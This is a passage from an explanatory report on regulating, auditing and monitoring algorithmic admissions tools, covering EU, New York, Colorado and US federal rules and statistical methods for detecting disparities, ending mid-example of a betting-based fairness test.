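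- Data governance: the provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. A provider that trains a model on old essay scores should therefore ask whether the original readers were biased.
- Human oversight: the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits and override it. The university must assign trained staff to do this. The Act specifically mentions the danger of relying too much on a machine's output.
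- Logging: the system must automatically record events during use, and the university must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Fundamental rights assessment: before first using the system, a public university, or a private one that provides a public service, must describe who could be harmed, how, and what it would do about it. It must send the results to the supervising authority and update the assessment if the circumstances change.
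- Monitoring by the deployer: the university must monitor the system by following the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system threatens fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.
- Monitoring by the provider: after sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it remains in use.

The rights assessment is essentially done once, while the monitoring continues throughout use. The Act requires no particular calculation for either, and sets no impact ratio, minimum frequency for comparing groups or rule on small samples. A university could monitor for crashes and wrong scores without comparing women's results with men's, if the provider's instructions did not require it. Good instructions could require that comparison after every admissions round, so much will depend on technical standards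 and on how strict regulators are.

The provider is also badly placed to measure discrimination on its own. It may know how the model scores essays, but the university has the admissions records. Someone has to combine those records with data on protected characteristics, and European privacy law restricts the use of that data. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for using it to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make group comparisons easier for universities that have collected the data.

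The Act leaves less to the institution's discretion than New York's law does. A provider can argue that its tool is not high-risk because it has no material influence on decisions, but this exemption is not available if the tool profiles people. Scoring essays to evaluate an applicant's abilities or character would probably count as profiling. The Act may still not cover simple formulas, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. DUO's score would probably be exempt on this basis.

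### The new European dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses include education, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. As of December 2026, a European university therefore does not yet have to meet these duties for an admissions tool.

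The delay formally covers the chapter with the rules on classification, data, logging, oversight and deployers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The provider's duty to monitor a system after sale is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because the classification rules are postponed, that duty should in practice start on the same day as those rules.

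Some existing tools may have longer to comply. The 2024 Act generally exempted systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. A university's oldest software, which may have had the least testing, could therefore be among the last to come under the rules.

### Colorado's repeal

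Colorado's 2024 law covered decisions about educational enrolment and opportunity, among others. It would have required anyone using a high-risk system for such decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They would have had to assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, separately check each year that it was not causing discrimination, and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general within 90 days.

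None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general then said he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

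The new law still covers education but removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining duties are mainly to notify the people affected, keep records and provide human review. They apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which could cause the same arguments over coverage as the wording of New York's law. As of May, the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

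The change matters most for people who do not suspect discrimination. A rejected applicant who asks for a human review might get one mistake corrected, but the new law does not require anyone to compare results across groups.

| | New York City | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Impact ratios by sex and race | Data bias and performance, with no set measure | Risk of discrimination, with no set measure |
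| Who measures | Independent auditor hired by the employer | Provider and deployer | Deployer or its contractor |
| How often | Every year | Before and throughout use | Every year and after substantial changes |
| Who sees the results | The public | Mainly regulators | The attorney general, on request |
| After a bad result | No action required | Suspend use, report and correct | Report discrimination to the attorney general |

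### The case for compulsory audits

Ajunwa (2021) argues in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* that anti-discrimination law already gives employers a duty of care to avoid practices that restrict equal opportunity, so those that choose to use an algorithm should have to audit it regularly and keep the records an audit needs. Ajunwa describes an applicant in his fifties who cannot submit a form because its menu of graduation dates goes back only to 2000. The system may keep no record of his attempt, so an audit of completed applications would miss him. A badly designed university application form could exclude people in the same way.

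A common calculation should also allow comparisons between institutions and over time. In New York it has not, partly because auditors interpreted the calculation differently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the best-performing group is the benchmark. Most of these problems look fixable. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format, version numbers for tools and a ban on overwriting old reports. A university regulator could require the same, and universities often have better demographic data than employers.

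Compulsory audits may also deter institutions from using questionable tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A 2024 Columbia News Service headline, "City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back", describes the same reaction. Applicants may not benefit, however, because the human recruiters who replace a tool may discriminate more than it did, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

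### Cost and narrow measures

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients often asked first whether an audit was a good use of resources. Much of the work is getting data from vendors. New York's law doesn't require them to cooperate, and they may cite trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. A small college would face the same negotiations as a large one, but its results would be less informative because it has fewer applicants. Requiring vendors to supply test data to every customer would be cheaper than having each college negotiate separately.

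A narrow measure can also give false reassurance. New York requires no figures on disability or age, and an audit can satisfy the law without testing the cut-off an employer uses. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. These gaps are a good reason to require better measures rather than none.

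New York's rules require a new audit only once a year, even if the vendor replaces the model in the meantime. Under such a rule, a university that makes most of its decisions in one season could comply by auditing last year's model on last year's applicants. The Earnest settlement avoids this problem by requiring new tests after a model update.

### Auditors paid by the organisations they audit

An auditor in New York is not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Brookings argues that relying on clients for business can make audits less valuable to the public, since auditors that clients dislike may not stay in business.

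The interviews by Groves and colleagues show how this can happen. Some auditors also sold advice on data management or AI policy, which two of them said was more lucrative than auditing. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit. One auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, and the study does not show that others did, but a reader of a published audit report could not tell whether the records had been picked this way.

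Independence also has drawbacks. Some auditors said that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. An auditor who can advise a university on fixing a biased tool may help applicants more than one who only reports a ratio. One solution is to have one firm help prepare the data or repair the model and another certify the result. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

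Brookings proposes that clients pay before they see the results, that auditors have no other financial relationship with them, and that auditors control what they publish. It also suggests making auditors legally liable for negligent work and having a public body check a sample of audits. The EU AI Act, however, lets a provider of an admissions system certify its own compliance without an outside auditor. Regulators can still demand the provider's documents, but a university that wants an independent test before buying will have to arrange one itself.

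## Federal collection of American admissions data

American universities rarely have to test their admissions tools, but the federal government now collects much of the data such a test would use. The Education Department has a new admissions survey, and the Justice Department demands records from the universities it investigates. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, who had just resigned as head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in November 2026 that dozens of universities were sending data every quarter. Admissions results are therefore under recurring outside scrutiny, but investigators are looking for colleges that favour Black and Hispanic applicants because of their race. They are not testing for disparate impact, which can lead to the opposite conclusion.

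### The 2023 ruling and the retreat from disparate impact

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that colleges may not give applicants an advantage because of their race. The Court used Title VI to hold Harvard, a private university, to the same standard as the public University of North Carolina. Colleges may still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life" (opinion quoted in Sanchez, 2026, *DOJ Accuses UCLA Law School of Discrimination in Admissions*), but they must credit the applicant's experience or character, not race itself. Human readers have difficulty applying that distinction consistently, and a model trained on their scores might not learn it at all.

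The federal government has meanwhile stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI rules. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact test from its Title VI regulations that December, and the Education Department did the same seven months later. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) read the opinion as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims.

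Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A later administration can quickly reverse a legal opinion or an executive order, but would have to write new regulations to restore the Title VI test. The employment test is in a statute, so only Congress can repeal it, though courts could still strike it down.

### The admissions survey

In August 2025 Trump told colleges that receive federal money to supply their admissions data. The Education Department then created the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) to collect test scores, grades and family incomes, broken down by race and sex, for everyone who applied, was admitted or enrolled (Garcia, 2026, *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*).

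The first round asked for seven years of data, which most colleges did not have. In a survey of 596 institutions by the Urban Institute, a think tank, and the Association for Institutional Research, 17% had all the undergraduate data and 15% had all the graduate data. Alonso (2026) reports in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* that some had not kept records of applicants who never enrolled. Without those records, an auditor cannot tell who was rejected and so cannot calculate a selection rate.

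The department also skipped the expert panel that normally reviews new data collections. Unclear definitions made the work harder, according to 87% of the institutions. Inconsistent definitions can create false differences between colleges. If a college admits 500 people, its admission rate is 25% if it counts 2,000 completed applications but 20% if it counts all 2,500 that people started. Comparing groups within one college would be misleading if one group left more applications unfinished.

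Some institutions have challenged the survey in court. In April 2026, a federal judge extended a temporary restraining order for members of certain associations (RAMC, 2026). After the Justice Department opened more investigations in June, The College Fix reported that Trump's demand was still in litigation.

Even a complete survey would be a poor audit of software because it collects the results of the whole admissions process. A disparity in those results could come from an essay-scoring model, a human reader or a rule on test scores.

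### The demand for Harvard's records

The Justice Department's investigations seek more detailed data than the survey. JD Supra's *Beyond Undergrad* describes demands that medical schools provide seven years of individual applicant records, along with internal communications and information on ties to donors and alumni. Analysts can use individual records to compare applicants with the same grades and scores, which they cannot do with separate totals for grades and for scores.

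Harvard has resisted the department's request for five years of data on applicants to its undergraduate college, medical school and law school, including grades, test scores, essays, activities, race and admissions decisions, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data* (2026). Harvard argued that the department had not engaged with its objections to the scope and burden of the request. The department sued in February 2026.

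Judge Myong Joun dismissed the case on 2 November on procedural grounds. Before an agency sues a university, the agency must tell the university that it is not complying and determine that voluntary compliance cannot be secured. Joun found that the government had not adequately shown that it had taken these steps. He did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or whether it might eventually have to provide the data. Quinn (2026) reported in *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now* that the government can sue again and that the department said it would file an amended complaint.

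Harvard's refusal is unusual. Dhillon said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities and that all but a couple were cooperating. The Civil Rights Division has traditionally relied on statisticians, but Dhillon said its staff were exploring whether to use AI to analyse the data. She did not say which tools they were considering or what the tools would do.

Faster analysis would also let the department make more comparisons, which would produce more false alarms unless it corrected for the number of comparisons. If it made ten independent comparisons at each of 100 universities that treated every group identically, about 40 of them would show at least one disparity that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

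### The findings against medical and law schools

*OSU College of Medicine Discriminated, DOJ Claims* (Alonso, 2026) reported that by 21 October 2026 the administration had found discrimination at a medical or law school ten times that year, and that 20 similar investigations were still open. The College Fix's *Justice Department to review Duke medical school* (2026) reported that the Justice Department received another case a week later, against Duke's medical school. The department tries to negotiate a settlement after each finding and says it will sue if that fails.

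The findings rest heavily on MCAT scores, from the medical school admission test, and LSAT scores, from the law school equivalent:

| School | Month in 2026 | Main statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Yale School of Medicine | May | Median MCAT scores of students admitted for 2025: Asian and white 524, Black 518, Hispanic 517 |
| UC Davis School of Medicine | June | Admission rates for Black and Hispanic applicants up to six times those for white and Asian applicants |
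| UCLA School of Law | October | Half of admitted Black applicants had LSAT scores at or below those of 90% of admitted white applicants |
| Ohio State College of Medicine | October | Median MCAT scores of students admitted for 2025: Asian 517, Hispanic 515, Black 514 |

These analyses test for disparate treatment, because the 2023 ruling prohibits colleges from treating applicants differently by race. An unequal result alone does not prove disparate treatment, so the department combines the statistics with evidence of intent.

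Some of that evidence is weak. The Justice Department's letter to Yale (2026) cites a slide that contained only the words "Admissions post-SCOTUS". The department infers that staff received spoken instructions to consider race, but the slide is equally consistent with instructions not to consider it.

The letter's comparison over time is more useful. Yale had told the Supreme Court that no race-neutral method would achieve the diversity it needed, yet the gaps in admitted students' scores barely changed after the ruling. Yale may have continued to consider race, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The letter does not give applicants' scores. It says that Black students' scores fell in 2025, although its tables show the median rising from 517 to 518.

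At Ohio State, the department focused on "super screeners", who review randomly selected applications a second time to prevent large differences in scoring. Unlike the first screeners, they can see an applicant's race. The department inferred from this and from the racial disparities that the college had discriminated intentionally. Ohio State said it did not consider race, complied fully with the law and would contest the findings.

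The applicant records could help show whether super screeners caused the disparity. If the screeners raised the scores of Black applicants more often than those of white applicants with the same first score, that would be much better evidence than their access to race alone. If their changes were similar across groups, the screeners probably did not cause it.

### The claim of 29 times higher odds

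According to the Yale letter, a Black applicant had "as much as 29 times higher odds" of an interview than an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. The College Fix reported that Dhillon posted that such an applicant was "29 times more likely" to get an interview, which is a different claim. If an Asian applicant has a 5% chance of an interview, multiplying the odds by 29 gives a Black applicant a 60% chance, which is 12 times as likely. The two measures are close only when both chances are very small.

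Even a twelvefold difference between equally qualified applicants would be strong evidence. But the letter does not describe the statistical model or give the number of applicants behind the figure, and "as much as" suggests that it is the largest of several estimates. Small groups can easily produce extreme results. Suppose a college interviews 5 of 100 Asian applicants and 6 of 10 Black applicants with similar credentials. The odds ratio is 28.5, but it would be 8.1 if the college had interviewed three fewer Black applicants.

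Experts have questioned the government's evidence and analysis, according to Times Higher Education's *Medical School admissions investigated by US government* (2026). The department could answer much of this criticism by publishing its model, the size of each group and the range of uncertainty.

### How the same records can give opposite verdicts

Comparing the average scores of admitted students can suggest racial preference where there is none. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test and considers nothing else:

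| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 90 | 300 | 30 |
| Applicants scoring 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Applicants scoring 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants scoring below 70 | 500 | 810 |
| Admission rate | 50% | 19% |
| Median score of admitted students | 90 | 70 |

The college applied the same cut-off to everyone. The medians differ by 20 points because more applicants from group A scored far above it. Someone who saw only the admitted students might wrongly conclude that the college favoured group B.

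A disparate-impact test would compare admission rates and show a problem in the opposite direction. Group B's impact ratio is 0.38, well below four-fifths, so the college would have to justify its test and cut-off.

A better test for disparate treatment compares admission rates among applicants with the same score. In the example, these rates are identical. The Justice Department (2026) said that UCLA Law had rejected white and Asian applicants with the same LSAT scores as Black and Hispanic applicants whom it admitted. This comparison is closer to the better test, but the same would be true of almost any law school that considers more than the LSAT. Admission rates by race at each score would be far more informative, but the department's announcement did not include them.

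The figures for UC Davis are harder to explain this way, because the Justice Department compared admission rates as well as the scores of admitted students. If white and Asian applicants were admitted at a sixth of the rate for other applicants, their impact ratio would be 0.17. Disparate-impact tests protect white and Asian applicants too, so UC Davis would fail the first step of the test. It could then defend its methods, for example by showing that they selected future doctors who were more likely to work in areas with a shortage. In a disparate-treatment case, the outcome would depend on whether UC Davis had chosen those methods because of race.

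### What grades and test scores leave out

Medical and law schools also consider essays, interviews, recommendations and experience, so two applicants with the same grades and scores may not be equally strong. Public universities may prefer residents of their own state, and some colleges favour applicants related to donors or alumni. If these factors differ between racial groups, they could create or hide a gap in admission rates among applicants with the same scores.

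The importance of a gap also depends on how well the test predicts performance. Alonso reports that the average MCAT score among people who entered American medical schools in 2025 was just over 512. Ohio State's medians of 514 for Black students and 517 for Asian students were both higher. A three-point difference could still be evidence of preference if it appeared among otherwise similar applicants, but it does not show that the Black students were unqualified.

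Adding more factors to the analysis would not solve the problem. If interviewers gave Black applicants higher marks because of their race, comparing applicants with the same interview mark would hide the preference. An analyst would need to examine how the college produced the marks, perhaps by having a separate panel rescore a sample.

### The case that disparate-impact law suits algorithms

Many legal scholars argue that algorithms make discrimination law harder to enforce. Kim and Eisler argue the opposite, because three properties make software easier to test than people:

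- Consistency: a model applies the same criteria to everyone, so a disparity in its results is not a mixture of thousands of separate judgements. Individual answers from a language model may vary, but the overall pattern remains measurable.
- Replicability: investigators can run the model again with one input changed. This also lets them test a less discriminatory alternative instead of arguing about what it might do.
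- Flatness: a model is one process with fixed weights, while a person's decision combines explicit criteria, moods, habits and unconscious bias. Investigators can measure its results without understanding its inner workings.

Algorithms can help plaintiffs in employment cases, who must usually identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart, partly because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. In 2025 a federal court allowed a collective action over Workday's AI hiring software to proceed, calling the software a "unified policy".

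The UC Davis medical school used a formula, the Davis Scale, to rank applicants by disadvantage and adjust the effect of their grades and MCAT scores. An auditor with the records could recalculate the rankings without the scale and count how many applicants moved above or below the cut-off. Interviews cannot be tested this way, because an interviewer cannot forget one consideration and repeat the interview.

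Kim and Eisler think that few cases have succeeded mainly because applicants do not know that an algorithm assessed them and cannot see how it treated others. They propose letting testers sue after submitting invented applications, requiring organisations to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to aggregate results.

In admissions, however, the main obstacle is legal rather than a shortage of information. The federal government already collects outcomes by race and sex, but its agencies have abandoned the disparate-impact test, and private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules since 2001. Better data would therefore not give a rejected applicant a disparate-impact claim under Title VI, though it might help prove intentional discrimination or become useful if a later administration restored the rules.

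The argument from flatness also applies only to the model. If staff choose whether to follow its score, the full decision is again a mixture of judgements, as it was at DUO, where staff caused most of the disparity. A college that replaces its model every year also has to keep the old versions so that investigators can rerun them.

### Whether a college may correct its model

A college might find that its essay-scoring model disadvantages Black applicants. Pauline Kim argued before the 2023 ruling that the law allows a college to revise such a model for future applicants, and prefers voluntary corrections of this kind. Kim and Eisler, who support disparate-impact law, acknowledge that redesigning a model with race in mind may now conflict with the Constitution's equal protection requirement.

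The risk depends on the correction. Adding points for Black applicants, or giving them a lower cut-off, would be disparate treatment. Removing an input because it predicts success poorly is much safer, since the college would have a good reason to remove it whatever its effect on each group. The difficult case is choosing between two equally accurate models by picking the one with the smaller disparity, because the college would have used racial data to make the choice even though the model itself scores applicants without using race.

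The Justice Department's case against UC Davis suggests that the department might object to this too. The Davis Scale uses factors such as family income and parents' education. The department treats these as proxies for race because, it says, the school adopted them to admit more students from underrepresented minorities and get around the 2023 ruling. Critics reply that the ruling allows colleges to consider socioeconomic disadvantage and seek a diverse student body without using race in individual decisions. If legality depends on a college's motive, one college could lawfully use a formula that would be unlawful at another.

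The Yale letter gives colleges a reason not to look for disparities. It cites a staff presentation on race-neutral admissions as evidence of intent to discriminate, and an audit report that compared alternative models by race could be used the same way. The letter also mentions, without calling it improper, that Yale withheld some documents as legally privileged.

Avoiding audits is also risky, because a model may favour minority applicants without anyone intending it. Arcuschin and colleagues found this in four of the seven models they tested. A college using one of those models could be giving the kind of preference that the Justice Department is looking for. A paired test could detect this, and making the model treat paired applications alike would not favour any group. The law is least certain about disparities that remain after that correction.

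## How monitoring during use would work

After a college corrects its model in response to an audit, drift can undo the correction. Drift is a change over time in the applicants, the policy or the model that alters a tool's results. American admissions has changed a lot since 2020, as many colleges stopped requiring test scores and the Supreme Court then barred preferences based on race. Continuous monitoring could detect such changes during the admissions season, early enough to fix some problems before offers go out.

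### How a policy change alters a ranking

Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of removing race from a ranking model in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*. They used 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained the model on three years of admissions decisions, then ranked the fourth year's 15,540 applicants by predicted chance of admission. The highest-ranked fifth formed a top pool, whose applications staff would read first.

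When the model could use race, 53% of applicants in the top pool were Black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander. Without race, that share fell to 20%. The pool's academic strength hardly changed, with the average test percentile rising from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

But the same change raised the impact ratio from 0.17 to 0.78. These minorities were 16.3% of applicants, so the original model put about 65% of them and 11% of everyone else in the top pool, while the new model put in about 25% and 19%. A monitor that checked only for low ratios would have recorded a great improvement, while one that checked for sudden changes would have raised an alarm. A college needs to decide beforehand which of these it wants to detect, and preferably record both.

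### Models that disagree about the same applicant

Lee and colleagues also tested how much an applicant's place in the top pool depended on luck. They trained the same kind of model 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of the same past applications. None of these models had a better claim to be the right one than the others. For each applicant, the researchers calculated the chance that two of the models, picked at random, would agree:

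agreement = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ [*M*(*M* − 1)]

Here *a* is the number of models that put the applicant in the top pool, *b* is the number that did not, and *M* is the total. If 900 models include an applicant and 100 do not, the agreement is 0.82. The researchers called a result consistent if agreement was at least 0.95, which requires about 975 of the 1,000 models to give the same answer.

| Applicant's result across 1,000 models | Model with race | Model without race |
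|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the model | 31% | 42% |

The top pool holds 20% of applicants, so with race included, more than half of those in it were people whom another model might well have left out. Without race, the share was three-quarters. Lee and colleagues could not measure how much the reading order affected final decisions, but a university that fills its places as it reads would presumably admit some of these people because of chance differences in how the model was trained.

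Two versions of a model can put the same number of women in the top pool even though many of the women are different. Comparing group averages would not reveal this. Before replacing a model, a college should therefore run the old and new versions on the same applicants and count how many move into or out of the top pool. Averaging the predictions of many models, which Lee and colleagues suggest studying, might make the ranking more stable. Staff could also read the files of applicants just above and just below the cut-off.

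### Six years across a change in test policy

Making test scores optional changed what models learned and which applicants they misclassified. In *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, Van Busum and Fang (2024) studied direct admission to the science school of a large urban university from 2017 to 2023. They trained one model on about 11,600 applicants who had to submit scores and another on about 7,900 who did not have to. In the earlier period, test scores were by far the most important input, with an importance of 0.28, compared with 0.06 for school grades. In the later period, the model did not use test scores, and the importance of grades was 0.28.

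The researchers then counted the applicants whom the university had admitted but the model would have rejected. These are averages over 500 random divisions of the data into training and test sets:

| Share of admitted applicants the model would reject | Scores required | Scores optional |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Non-white | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| Parents attended college | 8.4% | 4.6% |
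| First-generation | 14.8% | 5.8% |

Van Busum and Fang treated a gap of more than five percentage points as bias, a threshold they describe as somewhat subjective. The racial gap in wrongful rejections fell from 5.6 points to 2.9, so it no longer counted as bias. But non-white applicants were 1.7 times as likely as white applicants to be wrongly rejected before the change and 1.8 times as likely afterwards, so the gap did not shrink in relative terms. The first-generation gap shrank in both percentage points and relative terms.

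The two models were trained on different groups of applicants, so the study shows what retraining can do, not how a single model performs over time. The later period also includes the pandemic. A third model, trained on all six years without the test scores, shows the risk of simply deleting an input. It wrongly rejected 16.5% of non-white applicants and 8.5% of white ones. Many of the decisions it was trained to reproduce had depended on the missing scores.

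Repeating the test also mattered. On a single division of the data, the third model's rate of wrongly admitting applicants differed by 3.2 points between men and women, which is under the threshold, but the average difference over 500 divisions was 5.6 points, which is over it. A one-off audit using only that single division would have passed the model.

### Drift when nobody touches the model

A model's fairness can change even if its outputs stay the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, where cheaper homes had long been valued too highly relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices in cheap neighbourhoods rose faster than elsewhere while official values did not change, so the disparity shrank by nearly a fifth before the county revalued any homes. The county's new algorithm then halved the disparity in Chicago but had no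 detectable effect in the suburbs. An auditor who saw only one of these places would have overestimated or underestimated the algorithm's effect.

Liu argues that audits should happen when the market changes rather than on a fixed schedule. For a university, the equivalent would be a change in the applicant pool. A sharp rise in the share of applicants who withhold test scores, for example, could trigger a new comparison between groups even if the model is the same as last year's.

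Retraining a model does not reliably make it perform equally well for different groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) checked models that predict complications after surgery every quarter for ten years, using data from 1.7 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. Updating the models sometimes restored equal performance between groups and sometimes widened the gap. The updating process used only performance across all patients, and men had about 91% of the operations, so a change that helped men could easily count as an overall success. In the pneumonia model, the gap between men and women narrowed on one measure of accuracy and widened on another. A hospital or college therefore has to choose its measure before it can say whether an update helped.

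### Finding the stage where a gap grows

McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, show why one measurement at the end is not enough. Centennial College in Ontario uses an early-warning system to identify new students who may not finish their programmes, so that staff can offer them help. The researchers rebuilt the system from the college's records and design documents and followed the differences between groups through it:

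1. In the training data, 73% of domestic women completed their programmes, compared with 59% of domestic men.
2. Among domestic students who did not finish, the model wrongly predicted success for 32% of the women and 23% of the men. For those aged 36 to 40, the figure was 61%.
3. The system then sorted students by predicted success, labelling the bottom 23% high risk, the next 27% medium and the rest low. This widened the gap between men and women in the high-risk category from 36% to 40%.

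In the end, 74% of the men who would not finish were labelled high risk, but only 63% of the women. Since the label brings help, these women were less likely to get it. Most of the gap came from the data and the model, and the sorting added a modest amount. But the sorting is the easiest part to change, because the college could set different cut-offs without rebuilding anything.

The audit used a replica, which may differ from the live system. It also had no data on race, disability or the help students received. The college would need to record that help to know whether staff narrowed the gap or widened it, as DUO's employees did when they chose whom to visit.

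### A monitor for one admissions cycle

Suppose a university uses one model to score essays and another to rank applicants, and then has staff make the decisions. It would need to measure at every point where someone can drop out, lose marks or move down the list:

| Stage | What the system records | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Forms started and submitted, missing information | Share who finish the form, share without test scores |
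| Essay score | Text, score, time, model version | Average score, average gap between model and reader |
| Ranking | Inputs, position, pool | Share who reach the top pool |
| Staff review | Reader's score, any override and the reason | Share whom staff move up or down |
| Offer | Decision and scholarship | Admission rate, award among students with equal need |

Every record needs a field for the model version, because a vendor may replace a language model in the middle of the season. The university should also keep old versions of the models it controls.

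Admissions staff should not see the protected characteristics. A separate office, perhaps the one that already prepares the university's official statistics, can hold them in a table with a code for each applicant. That office would match the codes with the admissions records and return only group totals, much as Statistics Netherlands did for the DUO audit. Before the application form opens, the university has to decide which characteristics to ask about.

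In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a free tool that recalculates a chosen measure as decisions arrive, plots it and issues a warning when it crosses a threshold. A rule comparing two groups' selection rates can be written in one line. They tried the tool on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025. Over 90% of decisions on Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. The share for German often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, so an auditor who sampled one Sunday would have missed the difference between languages.

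FairMon can also pull early estimates towards an expected value, so that the first few decisions do not set off a warning. A common way to do this is

adjusted rate = (number selected + *k* × expected rate) ÷ (number of applicants + *k*)

If a college has admitted one of the first two applicants from a group, the raw rate is 50%. With an expected rate of 25% and *k* = 20, the adjusted rate is 27%. The adjustment has less effect as more decisions arrive. The adjustment makes false alarms rarer, but the college cannot work out from it how often to expect them.

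The university could send warnings to a named official outside the admissions office, who must investigate within two working days of a reliable disparity and record what they did. If the evidence shows an impact ratio below 0.8, or if an untested model version has gone into use, that official should be able to pause the tool without asking the people who bought it. When to pause is a matter of judgement. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this among the unsolved problems for medical AI, and universities have not solved it either.

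If Virginia Tech stopped using its essay model halfway through a season and went back to two human readers, it would need almost 4,000 extra hours of reading. A university can't really pause its model unless it has set aside the money and readers to replace it. Those readers may also be no fairer than the model, so the measurements should continue while it is off.

### Why constant checking causes false alarms

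Repeating a test every week raises the risk of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups or universities at once does. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the risk for medical researchers who kept checking whether one treatment was ahead. The right-hand column below gives the risk if every test used entirely new data instead:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | False alarm, checking accumulating data | False alarm, independent tests |
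|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The risk of a false alarm grows more slowly when each check includes all the data so far, because successive checks mostly cover the same people. In week 20 of a steady season, 95% of the applicants in the test were also in the week 19 test. An admissions office that tested its running totals every week for 20 weeks would still have a one-in-four chance of wrongly flagging a fair tool as discriminatory, compared with 64% if it tested each week's new applicants separately.

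The problem is common in AI monitoring. *Who Drifted (2026)* describes the industry standard for checking language-model evaluations as a test repeated after every new observation, without correction. This test raised a false alarm on 67% of the drift-free data streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

Pocock's method requires stronger evidence at each check. With 20 planned checks, each result must be significant at the 0.75% level, which means a *z* of about 2.67 instead of 1.96. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. An office can do this with a spreadsheet, but it has to fix the number of checks in advance. If a dean later asks for more, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

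### Betting against the tool

Other tests stay valid however often someone looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one as a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the tool favours group A. Each round uses one new applicant from each group, and the stake changes like this:

new stake = old stake × [1 + *λ*(*A* − *B*)]

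*A* is 1 if the tool selects the applicant from group A and 0 if it does not, and *B* is the same for group B. The size of the bet, *λ*, can be anything from −1 to 1, but the sceptic must choose it before seeing the result. With *λ* = 0.25, the first five rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Selected | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | A only | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Neither | 1.00 | 1.25 |
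| 3 | B only | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 4 | A only | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 5 | A only | 1.25 | 1.46 |

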